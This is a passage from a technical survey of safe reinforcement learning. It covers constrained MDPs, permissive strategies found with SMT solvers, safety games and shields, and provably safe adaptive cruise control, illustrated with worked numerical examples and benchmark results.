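The designer also has to decide what counts as unsafe and how much of it to allow. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent, just as a badly designed reward can. They argue that separating cost from reward still helps, because a rule such as "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object that a positive limit makes sense for battery use or wear but not for collisions with people. Because no particular number of catastrophic failures is acceptable, they see the limit of 25 as a setting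 of the algorithm that has been treated as part of the problem.

### Setting the budget to zero

Wagner and colleagues propose a budget of zero, which is equivalent to the hard requirement. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the probability of incurring any cost is zero. Discounting does not change this, since it never reduces a positive cost to zero.

CPO can get stuck under this budget. Suppose an agent earns a reward for entering a room, where one of its two possible actions is unsafe. The best policy enters the room and takes the safe action. But an agent that starts by acting at random has some chance of taking the unsafe action, and the fastest way to lower its cost may be to stay out of the room. Wagner and colleagues prove that in an example of this kind, CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve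 only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, so the update can also improve the reward. In finite MDPs where a zero-cost policy exists, the idealised version converges to zero cost and the highest reward compatible with it. The practical version uses approximations and has only weaker, local guarantees. SB-TRPO doesn't try to prevent violations during training, which Wagner and colleagues assume happens in simulation.

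For hard safety requirements in a finite MDP, an optimal policy always exists if any policy meets the requirement. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, cite this result and show that it fails for other temporal requirements. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it waits at the start, and must eventually go to the depot, where it earns nothing. Waiting one more step always earns more, but waiting forever violates the requirement, so no policy is optimal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total reward approaches 10 without reaching it, and waiting 44 steps before leaving comes within 0.1. Zeitler and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy can get as close as desired to the best possible reward by pursuing reward for a fixed number of steps and then switching to satisfying the requirement. A polynomial-time algorithm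 can find such a policy.

### AlwaysSafe

An agent needs some prior knowledge to stay within its cost limit during training. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) assumes that an expert has supplied a correct abstract model of everything that affects the safety cost. This model merges states that differ only in details that don't affect this cost, such as the location of a robot's target. Two states can be merged if each action has the same cost in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities.

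In one of their test problems, with made-up names for its states, the agent enters room A with probability 0.9 or room B with probability 0.1. A risky action earns a reward of 1 in room A, and a safe action earns the same reward in room B. The risky action costs 1 in either room, and the budget is 0.1. The abstract model merges the rooms because they differ only in their rewards. The agent doesn't know the rewards or the chance of reaching each room.

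A policy based only on the abstract model takes the risky action with probability 0.1 in both rooms. Its expected cost is 0.1 regardless of how likely each room is, so it is safe from the first episode. However, its expected reward is only 0.18. The best policy never takes the risky action in room B and takes it in room A with probability 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111. This policy has the same expected cost and an expected reward of 0.2.

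An agent that moves to the better policy too early can exceed the budget. OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that Simão and colleagues compare against, plans with the most favourable model consistent with its data. If the chance of reaching room A could be as low as 0.8 given those data, it may take the risky action there with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The true expected cost is then 0.9 · 0.125 = 0.1125, which is above the budget of 0.1.

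AlwaysSafe also plans optimistically, but before it runs a policy it computes the highest expected cost of that policy over all models consistent with its data. If that cost is over budget, the most successful version of the algorithm plans again with a tighter budget and repeats the test. If no policy passes, it uses the abstract one. For example, when the data are consistent with a chance of room A between 0.85 and 0.95, a policy with a risky-action probability of 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105 passes the test and earns about 0.195. Simão and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, AlwaysSafe never runs a policy with an expected cost over the budget, where δ is the chosen chance that the true model is not among those consistent with the data.

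The experiments ran each of three small test problems 100 times. In the two-room problem, this version of AlwaysSafe reached the best possible reward within 5,000 episodes and stayed within the budget throughout. A simpler version that tested its policy without tightening the budget never switched from the abstract policy. In a grid world with a cliff, OptCMDP exceeded the budget for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe stayed within it and lost less reward while learning.

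"Safe" here means that the expected cost is within budget, and the best policy in the two-room problem still takes the risky action in one episode out of ten. The amount of knowledge required also varies. In the cliff world, every part of the state affected the cost, so the abstract model was the full model of movement and cost, and the agent only had to learn the rewards.

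## A robot that learns costs within a set of safe choices

Like AlwaysSafe, the method of Junges and colleagues needs a correct model of everything that affects safety, but it limits the probability of an accident instead of an expected cost. Their robot has to cross a grid to the opposite corner while a janitor moves at random. At each step, the robot either turns on the spot or drives one square forward, and its fuel use depends on the floor surface. The designers know how the robot moves and how likely the janitor is to go in each direction, but the robot learns how much fuel a surface requires only by driving on it. It has to use as little fuel as possible while keeping the probability of a collision to at most 0.1 per crossing.

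Model checking alone can't solve this. Combining the robot's MDP with a Markov chain for the janitor gives a larger MDP that tracks them both, and a model checker can use it to compute any policy's collision risk. But the model doesn't include the fuel costs, so a linear program like the one that found the delivery robot's coin-toss policy would have no objective to minimise. Q-learning alone would discover the costs, but the robot would sometimes drive into the janitor's path while learning them.

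Junges and colleagues compute a permissive strategy, which allows many safe policies, and let the robot learn within it. One round of Q-learning then covers every policy that the strategy allows. This avoids having to list all the safe policies and run each one until its fuel use is clear to find the one that uses the least fuel. With two actions in each of only 20 states, there are already more than a million deterministic policies to consider.

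### Three safe policies and one unsafe one

In the paper's small example, the risk limit is 0.3 and the robot makes at most two decisions. At the start it chooses between actions a and b, and at a later junction between c and d. The following probabilities are made up to match the paper's totals. Action a leads to the junction with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4; otherwise the run ends safely. At the junction, c leads to the hazard with probability 0.6 and d with probability 0.4. The four policies have these risks:

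| | then c | then d |
|---|---|---|
| first a | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| first b | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Three of the four policies are safe, and each of the four actions belongs to at least one safe policy. But a permissive strategy that allows all four actions also allows action a followed by action c, which has a risk of 0.36. The strategy has a separate list of allowed actions for each state, so it can't allow c only after b. A strategy with memory could do this by recording the first choice.

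Without memory, a safe set of choices has to exclude at least one safe policy. Allowing a, b and d is safe, with a worst risk of 0.24, but excludes the policy "b then c". Allowing b, c and d is equally safe but excludes "a then d". Either excluded policy could use the least fuel, and the designer can't tell which does until the robot has driven. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds a similar conflict for shields, which can't in general be both safe and maximally permissive.

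### Describing every safe policy

One way to describe all the safe policies is to list the combinations of actions that make any policy containing them break the risk limit. Junges and colleagues call each such combination a conflict set. It is minimal if removing any action makes safety possible again. (Their formal definition requires only one policy containing the combination to be unsafe, but their proof needs every such policy to be unsafe.) The small example has one minimal conflict set, consisting of actions a and c.

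The list of minimal conflict sets can become very long. Suppose that n doors in a row lead to a hazard, where n is even. At each door, a careless move always takes the robot through, while a careful move takes it through with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the run safely. If the risk limit is 0.5^(n/2 + 1), the robot has to be careful at n/2 + 1 doors or more, so any n/2 careless moves form a minimal conflict set. With four doors, the limit is 0.125, and any two careless moves raise the lowest possible risk to 0.25, which gives six minimal conflict sets. With 20 doors there are 184,756, and with 40 doors about 138 billion.

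Junges and colleagues take this as a strong indication that an exact description of all safe policies is impractical. But the result applies only to this kind of list. One sentence describes the safe policies in the door example ("be careful at n/2 + 1 doors or more"), and a strategy that counts careless moves could enforce it. Few real models have such a simple pattern, so the researchers settle for a permissive strategy that contains some of the safe policies, and compute another if necessary.

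### The constraints

To find a safe permissive strategy, they write down what it must satisfy and pass these constraints to a solver. For each state s and action a, a true-or-false variable y(s,a) records whether the strategy allows a in s. For each state, a number p(s) between 0 and 1 stands for the highest risk from s under any allowed behaviour. With λ as the risk limit, there are four kinds of constraint:

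1. p(start) ≤ λ.
2. In every state, y(s,a) is true for at least one action.
3. p(s) = 1 in every bad state, such as a collision.
4. If y(s,a) is true, then p(s) ≥ Σ P(s,a,s′) · p(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′.

In the small example, allowing c forces p(junction) to be at least 0.6. Allowing a as well forces p(start) to be at least 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36, which contradicts the first constraint. Without c, p(junction) can be 0.4 and p(start) can be 0.24, so a, b and d can all stay.

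The fourth constraint is an inequality, so p(s) can be higher than the true worst risk but never lower. This bound still holds if the robot switches between allowed actions during a run, because switching never carries a higher risk than the worst fixed policy. Without this property, the limit would not apply during Q-learning, which constantly changes the policy. The limit applies to each crossing separately, so collisions can still add up over many practice runs.

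The solver is Z3, a program for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which searches for values that satisfy a mixture of logical and numerical constraints. Z3 can return any solution, including one that allows only one action per state and leaves the robot nothing to explore. The prototype therefore keeps adding actions until no more fit, but the result is only locally maximal. If it allows action a first, it can never add action c, even if c would have been more useful. Mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum when some unknowns must be whole numbers, could maximise the number of allowed actions directly. Junges and colleagues chose SMT because it can accept new constraints without restarting.

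### The learning loop

Before the robot has driven anywhere, the method needs a lower and an upper limit on the cost of each move. It initially assumes that every move costs as little as its lower limit allows, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute a safe permissive strategy that satisfies all the constraints so far.
2. Run Q-learning with only the allowed actions. The estimates start out too optimistic, which encourages the robot to try moves it knows little about. This round reveals the costs of the moves it makes and the cheapest policy within the strategy.
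3. Compute the lowest expected cost in the whole model, ignoring the risk limit and using the lower limits for moves the robot has not yet tried. No safe policy can cost less.
4. Stop if the best policy so far meets the cost target or equals this lower bound. Otherwise, add a constraint that excludes the policy just learned, and return to step 1.

The new constraint requires the next strategy to forbid at least one of the learned policy's choices. Suppose the first strategy allows a, b and d, and the robot learns that "a then d" has the lowest cost. The next strategy must forbid a or d. It could allow b, c and d, which would let the robot try "b then c" for the first time. The constraint never excludes any other deterministic policy entirely, because a strategy can allow that policy alone. When no strategy satisfies the constraints, the best policy found so far is optimal.

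Junges and colleagues prove that the method is sound, meaning that every policy it returns meets the risk limit under the model. They also prove that it is complete: if some safe policy meets the cost target, the method eventually finds one, because in the worst case it goes through every safe policy. Both claims assume correct probabilities for the robot and the janitor, and finding the lowest-cost policy in each round also requires Q-learning to converge.

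The encoding covers only deterministic policies that depend on the current state, so it would exclude the delivery robot's coin toss between the yard and the ring road. Junges and colleagues outline an extension that allows a fixed number of probability distributions over actions in each state, but it leads to non-linear constraints.

### Results on three benchmarks

The prototype ran on the janitor problem and two others. In the second, a machine such as a sawmill must follow a straight line. Higher speeds make it more likely to drift too far off the line, and the cost is the time or energy it needs. In the third, an explorer crosses a grid and must not travel too far without reaching its controller over one of two unreliable channels. The cost is energy, and communicating uses much more than moving.

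The table shows the results after the first permissive strategy and after the last one reported. "Time" is the total time spent computing strategies up to that point.

| Benchmark | States | Risk limit | Optimal safe cost | Strategies | Time | Lower bound | Best cost found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 88.6 | 1 | 813 s | 84 | 88.6 |
| | | | | 2 | 2,578 s | 84 | 88.6 |
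| Line, smaller | 455 | 0.01 | 716.0 | 1 | 41 s | 715.4 | 717.1 |
| | | | | 13 | 306 s | 715.9 | 716.5 |
| Line, larger | 625 | 0.12 | 966.0 | 1 | 304 s | 964.8 | 968.2 |
| | | | | 8 | 738 s | 965.6 | 966.7 |
| Explorer, smaller | 823 | 0.08 | 54.5 | 1 | 5 s | 0.3 | 113.3 |
| | | | | 3 | 105 s | 0.3 | 57.3 |
| Explorer, larger | 1,495 | 0.12 | 72.9 | 1 | 15 s | 0.42 | 163.1 |
| | | | | 7 | 1,319 s | 0.42 | 78.2 |

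In the janitor problem, the first strategy already contained an optimal safe policy, but the loop couldn't prove this because the lower bound was still 84. Computing a second strategy took another 29 minutes and changed neither the best cost found nor the lower bound. For the line-following machine, the best cost found was within about 0.1% of the lower bound, which is close enough for most purposes.

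The explorer's first strategies were quick to compute but had more than twice the optimal cost. In the smaller model, the best policy after three strategies was about 5% above the optimum. The lower bound of 0.3 was too low to show how close this was, because the bound ignores safety and so allows an explorer that never communicates, which uses very little energy but breaks the safety requirement.

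The bound can also be too low because it is calculated using the lowest possible cost for moves the robot hasn't tried. The robot learns some of the real costs as it drives, which is probably why the bounds for the line-following machine rose slightly. But it never tries a forbidden move, so it never learns what those moves cost. Even if every cost were known, a safe policy could reach the bound only if the risk limit didn't raise the lowest achievable cost. For the delivery robot, the bound would never rise above 1, the cost of the yard, although the lowest-cost single route within the risk limit costs 8. A designer with a cost target of 8 could stop the loop at that route, but otherwise the loop would have to run until no strategies were left.

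Junges and colleagues suggest using multi-objective model checking to compute a tighter bound, because it would account for the risk limit. With all costs known, that would raise the delivery robot's bound from 1 to 5.5, the cost of the coin toss. That is still below 8, so a search restricted to single routes would also need a bound restricted to single routes.

The computations took a long time for such small models. The janitor model, with 625 states, took more than 13 minutes on a laptop. The explorer model has 1,495 states, and 22 minutes were not enough to get within 7% of the optimum. The number of states explains only part of the difference, since the larger line-following model also has 625 states but needed only five minutes for its first strategy. Learning was not the bottleneck in these simulations, though a physical robot would also need time to drive.

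The experiments also showed that counting allowed actions is a poor measure of how much freedom a strategy gives. Suppose that forbidding one move at a doorway keeps the robot out of a room. The solver can then allow every move inside the room, because the robot never gets there. If the robot could enter, the solver might have to forbid ten dangerous moves inside. Keeping the robot out therefore scores higher, although it leaves the robot less to explore. Junges and colleagues conclude that only actions in reachable states should count, but any attempt to steer the solver towards reaching particular states slowed it drastically.

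### Two earlier uses of permissive strategies

The constraints build on a method that Dräger and others presented in 2014. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015), the extended version, describes a controller that must keep working when circumstances change. If one action becomes unavailable, the controller can use another allowed action without a new computation. For instance, the researchers computed a strategy for an Android stock-monitoring app that always leaves at least two data sources to choose from and keeps the expected response time within its limit.

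The method assigns a penalty to each action that a strategy might forbid, and looks for the safe strategy with the lowest total penalty. In the main example, a robot has to reach a location in at most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5. Both are within the limit, so the best strategy allows both. It forbids only one action, a move north later on, which it could also allow if the limit were 16 moves.

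Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy is NP-hard by reduction from the knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Their mixed-integer programs still handled models with up to about 100,000 states. With the faster of two solvers, a model with 96,666 states took less than four seconds. But one with 21,593 states took 209 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for computing a single policy. Solving time depends heavily on the number of actions available to the controller, because each action adds an integer variable. These times are for finding one strategy when the costs are known. Junges and colleagues may need many strategies, and they chose benchmarks with many choices and random outcomes.

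*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) had already proposed learning inside a permissive strategy. Its model has no probabilities. Two robots take turns on a grid, and the controlled robot must never collide with the other, whatever the other does. The rewards are unknown, so the controlled robot learns them with a variant of Q-learning that assumes the other robot always makes the most damaging move.

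Under this hard requirement, the conflict between a and c can't arise. An action is acceptable if, wherever it leads, the robot can still avoid a collision forever. This depends only on the current state, so the robot can allow every acceptable action without using up a shared risk budget. The resulting strategy contains all the safe policies. On a 10 × 10 grid, computing it took five minutes and learning took about 13 more. On a 4 × 4 grid, where the robot was rewarded for standing diagonally next to the other robot, the learned policy achieved the best possible worst-case reward from every state.

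The robot may also have a liveness requirement, such as visiting one of two corners infinitely often. It can always put off the next visit for one more move, but not forever, so no strategy of this kind contains exactly the policies that satisfy the requirement. Wen and colleagues add a counter that limits how long the robot may stay away. On a 3 × 3 grid, raising the limit from 4 to 20 increased the highest learned reward from 8.09 to 9.86, where 10 is the most any policy could earn. Learning time rose from about 10 seconds to 276.

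### Larger models

Some later methods avoid searching through sets of allowed actions. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) studies how to decide which of several computing tasks to run next. Its algorithms look ahead from the current state with a tree search, which uses advice from a safety game or a standard scheduling rule to keep exploration safe. The paper reports results for MDPs with 10^20 states and more, far beyond what probabilistic model checkers could handle. These results cover one type of scheduling problem, so they don't show that the janitor problem would be easy at that size.

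*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) addresses the conflict between a and c more directly. Its method adds a number to each state for the amount of risk the agent may still take. When the agent acts, it also chooses how much risk to allow itself in each possible next state. The average of these amounts, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed its current allowance, and each amount must be at least the smallest risk achievable from the state it is assigned to.

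In the small example, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.3. If it chooses b, it reaches the junction with probability 0.4, so it can have an allowance of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 there, which permits action c, with its risk of 0.6. If it chooses a, it reaches the junction with probability 0.6 and can have an allowance of only 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. It may then take d, or toss a fair coin between c and d, which has a risk of 0.5. Choosing a and then tossing the coin has a total risk of 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3. The allowance thus serves as the missing memory, and it also allows randomised policies, which the SMT encoding left out.

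Most of the preparation is computing the lowest achievable risk from each state, with a version of the iteration used for the grid robot. Plain value iteration can stop below the true value, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that give an upper bound. They prove that every policy that chooses actions using only the state and the allowance meets the risk limit, even if it hasn't finished learning. The closer the upper bound is to the true lowest risk, the less the restriction can reduce the reward. Because the allowance can take any value in a range, the learner can no longer keep a simple table with one row per state.

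Like the janitor method, this one requires knowing every transition probability that affects safety. *ProSh* (2025) adapts the risk allowance to learners without a model, but it relies on estimates of the risk. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) handles agents that can't observe the full state, such as a robot that loses sight of the janitor behind a wall. It computes permissive policies by adding constraints to a solver step by step, then uses those policies as shields. Some safe policies need more memory than the basic search allows, and finding them makes the method slower.

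## Cruise control with every collision ruled out

An adaptive cruise control keeps a car (the follower) at a steady speed and slows it down when it gets too close to the car ahead (the leader). The follower makes the most progress by staying close to the leader, so the distance between them is a natural cost. The safety requirement is that the cars must never touch, whatever the leader does. As with the turn-taking robots of Wen and colleagues, the designer can allow every acceptable action in each state, and the follower can then minimise its cost using only those actions.

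A cruise controller that only minimises cost can end up tailgating, just as the delivery robot ended up going through the yard. Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek note in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control* that existing systems are not safe in all driving conditions and need a human driver to supervise them.

### The safe gap

Every T seconds, the follower decides whether to accelerate at A or brake at B. The leader can brake no harder than B. If the follower accelerates, the worst case is that the leader starts braking at the same moment and the follower can't respond until the next decision.

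In that period the follower travels T·vf + A·T²/2 and reaches a speed of vf + A·T, where vf is its speed at the start. It then needs another (vf + A·T)²/(2B) to stop. Expanding the square gives vf²/(2B) + (A/B)(T·vf + A·T²/2), so the follower's total stopping distance is vf²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·vf). The leader, at speed vl, stops after vl²/(2B). The follower may therefore accelerate if

gap + vl²/(2B) > vf²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·vf).

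Comparing the cars' stopping points is enough. Once the follower is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap can't close and then open again.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. The follower covers 10.25 m while accelerating to 21 m/s and 44.1 m while braking, a total of 54.35 m. The leader stops after 40 m, so the follower can safely accelerate only if the gap exceeds 14.35 m. If it could decide only once a second, the gap would have to exceed 29.4 m. If holding its speed were also an option, that would require a gap of just over 10 m, so at 12 m the follower could hold its speed but not accelerate.

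This check covers only the next half second, but it prevents collisions for the whole trip. After any permitted acceleration, the follower can still stop behind the leader by braking. If it brakes, its stopping point stays the same, while the leader's can only move forward. So braking is still a safe option at every later decision.

The guarantee fails if the leader can stop faster than the model assumes. For example, if the leader hits a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the follower needs a gap of 54.35 m. Another car can also cut into the gap and leave the follower too close. Althoff and colleagues designed their controller to account for such cut-ins.

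### Solving a safety game

For two cars, the equations of motion give the safe gap directly. In most systems, a computer has to find the safe states by solving a safety game, in which the controller plays against its environment. The environment becomes an adversary that can choose any outcome the model considers possible, however unlikely. In a finite model, a policy has zero probability of an accident exactly when this adversary cannot cause one. The computation works as follows:

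1. Remove every state that is already an accident.
2. Remove every state in which, whatever the controller does, the environment can move to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that lead to remaining states whatever the environment does.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, if the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

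A tank that holds 1 litre while the valve has to stay closed for one more second may run dry, so the first round removes this state. The second round removes the state with 2 litres and two more seconds closed, because it can lead to the state just removed. With 3 litres and an open valve, the controller can still safely leave the valve open. It may not close the valve, although the tank could not run dry for another three seconds. The controller also may not open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The full game has 602 states.

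The rule keeps the system safe for the same reason the safe gap does. Every remaining state has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another remaining state, so a run that starts in a remaining state never reaches an accident.

The rule also never blocks a safe policy. The adversary can force an accident from any removed state, so a policy that is safe against every adversary never takes an action that could lead to such a state. The lowest-cost safe policy therefore remains available to the learner.

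"Safe" here means safe in every environment the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, that action would be dangerous in at least one of these environments, whatever the agent did afterwards. The real environment may be less dangerous, so the shield can block an action that would have been harmless.

### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. The second type also works with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

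When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the learner still needs feedback on the action it originally chose. A penalty teaches it to avoid that action without ever carrying it out. If it instead receives the reward for the replacement, it may keep choosing the unsafe action forever. The shield has to stay in place after training in both cases. The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

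The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so a learner with a convergence guarantee keeps that guarantee when shielded. This holds only if the learner observes the shield's state as well as the environment's, and the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions doesn't change over time.

The researchers tested shields on five tasks:

| Task | Safety requirement | Time to compute the shield | Result |
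|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | violations only without a shield |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 s | violations only without a shield |
| Car driving around a block | never hit a wall | 2 s | unshielded agent still crashed at the end of training, shielded agent never did |
| Seaquest, a submarine video game | surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | not reported | similar scores, no violations with a shield |
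| Water tank | the rules above | under 1 s | both agents found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

In the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for violations never reached the highest reward. In the larger grid, only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best path. Penalising corrected actions led to a longer route, so a shield can affect what the agent learns even when it prevents accidents.

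The shields were quick to compute because each model included only what mattered for safety. In Seaquest, the learner received the whole screen as input, but the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. It read these directly from the simulator, whereas a real vehicle would have to measure them. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main downside of shielding is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that such a model is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

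### First safe, then close

Larsen (2017) divides cruise control into two problems. The first is to find a strategy for the follower that prevents a crash whatever the leader does. The second is to find the policy within that strategy that takes the follower as far as possible without overtaking.

Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* solves both in Uppaal Stratego, a tool that combines game solving with learning. Once a second, each car chooses to accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and both cars can drive backwards. The follower chooses first, so the leader can respond in the most dangerous way. A crash means the distance between the cars has fallen to 5 units or less. If the follower drives at random, the probability of a crash within 100 seconds is about 0.85.

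Uppaal Stratego first solves the game with the leader as an adversary, which gives a permissive strategy that always keeps the distance above 5. When the leader is slower, the smallest safe distance grows with the square of the difference in speed, consistent with the braking formula. But the strategy also allows the follower to not drive at all or to reverse away from the leader, since neither causes a crash.

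For the second problem, the leader behaves randomly instead of adversarially. The tool simulates many trips and learns which of the allowed actions minimises the expected distance between the cars, added up over 100 seconds. This reduced the average distance from 138 units under the safe strategy to 24, and narrowed the range of the difference between the cars' speeds from −22 to 30 down to −4 to 4. If the assumptions about the leader's random behaviour are wrong, the follower may stay further back than necessary, but it still can't crash under the model used for the game.

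The game calculates distances only at whole seconds, so it could miss a collision in between. For example, suppose the follower is 2 units per second faster than the leader at one whole second and 2 units per second slower at the next. The distance is the same at both times but half a unit smaller midway between them. The 5-unit limit leaves a margin for errors of this size.

### Dividing continuous motion into regions

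In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compute shields for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball. They divide the possible positions and speeds into small regions and solve a safety game on the regions. They allow an action in a region only if it takes the system from every point in that region to a safe region. They prove that a safe strategy for this game is also safe for the original system, provided the game includes every possible move between regions.

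Finding all those moves exactly can be extremely slow or impossible. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate the system from evenly spaced points in each region and record where it goes. This may miss some moves, so the shield may allow a dangerous action. They call the result statistically safe.

They compared this sampling method with JuliaReach, a tool that overestimates where the system can go, so it never misses a possible move. In the test, a player had to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it at the right times. With 3.6 million regions and four sample points along each dimension, sampling produced a shield in 19 minutes. JuliaReach took 41 hours, but its shield was safe by construction. With a coarser time step, JuliaReach took more than 24 hours and wrongly concluded that no strategy was safe from the start.

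The result depends on the number of sample points. With 900,000 regions, the researchers found an unsafe run when they used two points per dimension, but none in a million runs when they used four. For an electronic voltage converter, two points per dimension on a coarse grid produced a shield that passed every test. Three points revealed enough additional moves that no safe strategy remained on that grid, and finding one required a finer grid.

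For cruise control, a grid of about 190,000 regions was too coarse for the method to find a safe strategy. With 1.5 million regions, it found one in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of sample points. Tests with a random driver under the shield then gave 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random driver because a trained one may avoid danger on its own and so rarely test the shield. But a trained driver could also exploit a gap in the shield more often than a random one would, if doing so lowered its cost.

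Adding the shield only after training made the follower much less efficient. In one comparison, a follower trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, while one trained without it and shielded afterwards had an average cost of 11,371. The second follower had learned to rely on actions blocked by the shield, which intervened about 13.5 times per run. Choosing the replacement actions to minimise cost reduced its average cost only to 10,768. For followers trained with penalties instead of a shield, higher penalties improved safety but didn't guarantee it.

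### A shield from a proof

Anyone who can prove a condition like the safe gap for all positions and speeds doesn't need to divide the state space into regions. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor apply formal verification to cars that coordinate with one another. Fulton and Platzer's method, Justified Speculative Control, turns such proofs into shields for reinforcement learning.

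*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* explains the method with a train that must stop before a given point on the track. The train can always brake, but it can accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards. Replacing the fixed point with the point where the car ahead would stop gives the safe-gap condition. The proof, in differential dynamic logic, covers every controller that follows these two rules. At run time, the shield only has to check one inequality before the train accelerates, and it brakes if the inequality fails.

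The proof includes the equations of motion, so it covers every moment between decisions and doesn't rely on a grid or samples. But an expert has to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted action preserves. For the train, the invariant is that braking now would stop it in time. Some proofs are automatic, but others need human help.

### Learning how well the brakes work

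A shield has to account for every possibility its model allows, so an uncertain model can make it very cautious. Suppose the follower can brake at anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², depending on the road, while the leader can still brake at 5 m/s². With both cars at 20 m/s, the follower needs a gap of 43.75 m before it can accelerate, instead of 14.35 m. If the road is dry, most of that distance is unnecessary.

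*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* addresses this by leaving the uncertain quantity as a parameter in the proof. The shield starts with a pessimistic bound and tightens it as measurements arrive, without repeating the proof. The safety condition must never become stricter as the bound tightens, so new measurements can't make a state that counted as safe unsafe.

Each measurement contains random error, so a better bound has some chance of being wrong. The system starts with a total allowance for this chance, for example one in a million, and each update uses up part of it. Suppose measurements of the follower's braking average 4.5 m/s², each with a standard error of 0.5 m/s², and an update is allowed a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong. The bound is then the average minus 5.2 · 0.5/√n, where n is the number of independent measurements. A single measurement of 4.5 m/s²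 gives a bound of 1.9 m/s², which is worse than the 3 m/s² the shield already assumes. Twenty-five measurements give a bound of about 3.98 m/s², which reduces the required gap to about 26 m.

The researchers prove that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the total allowance. When the allowance runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the agent can keep driving under the last ones. The guarantee limits risk but doesn't eliminate it, because measurement errors could still lead the shield to permit an unsafe action. It also holds only if the designer has described those errors correctly.

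The agent can learn when to use its allowance and how much weight to give each measurement, but it must make these choices without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could take many readings and keep only the most favourable one. The shield also never uses the same reading in more than one control cycle.

The method can handle quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of a railway. Suppose a measurement shows that the slope at one point adds at most 0.2 m/s² to the train's acceleration, and that this effect can change by no more than 0.01 m/s² per metre. Fifty metres further on, the effect is at most 0.7 m/s². The shield can use that value if it is lower than the limit for the whole track.

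*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, 

published in 2025, deals with a different kind of change, in which the safety requirement itself varies while the system is running. This happens, for instance, when a robot explores unknown territory. The designers compute a set of basic shields in advance, and a quick calculation adapts them to each new requirement. The researchers also prove that some safe action is always available when one requirement replaces another.

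### Software for building shields

Shields for grids with millions of regions can take up a lot of memory. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that computes shields for hybrid systems and stores them as compact decision trees. The tool shrinks each tree without changing which actions the shield allows. Uppaal Stratego can then use the shield directly during learning.

Tempest, which builds on the model checker Storm, computes shields for discrete probabilistic models. Until recently, users had to run it from the command line and connect its output to their learning software themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces TempestPy, a Python library that adds these shields to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments. To get a worst-case guarantee, the user replaces the model's random outcomes with an adversary's choices, as in the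 safety game.

The user still has to supply the model and a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states. The software generates the model for MinigridSafe, a set of small grid worlds, but engineers would have to write the model for a real car and specify in it how hard the car ahead can brake.

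## Pac-Man with a bounded risk of capture

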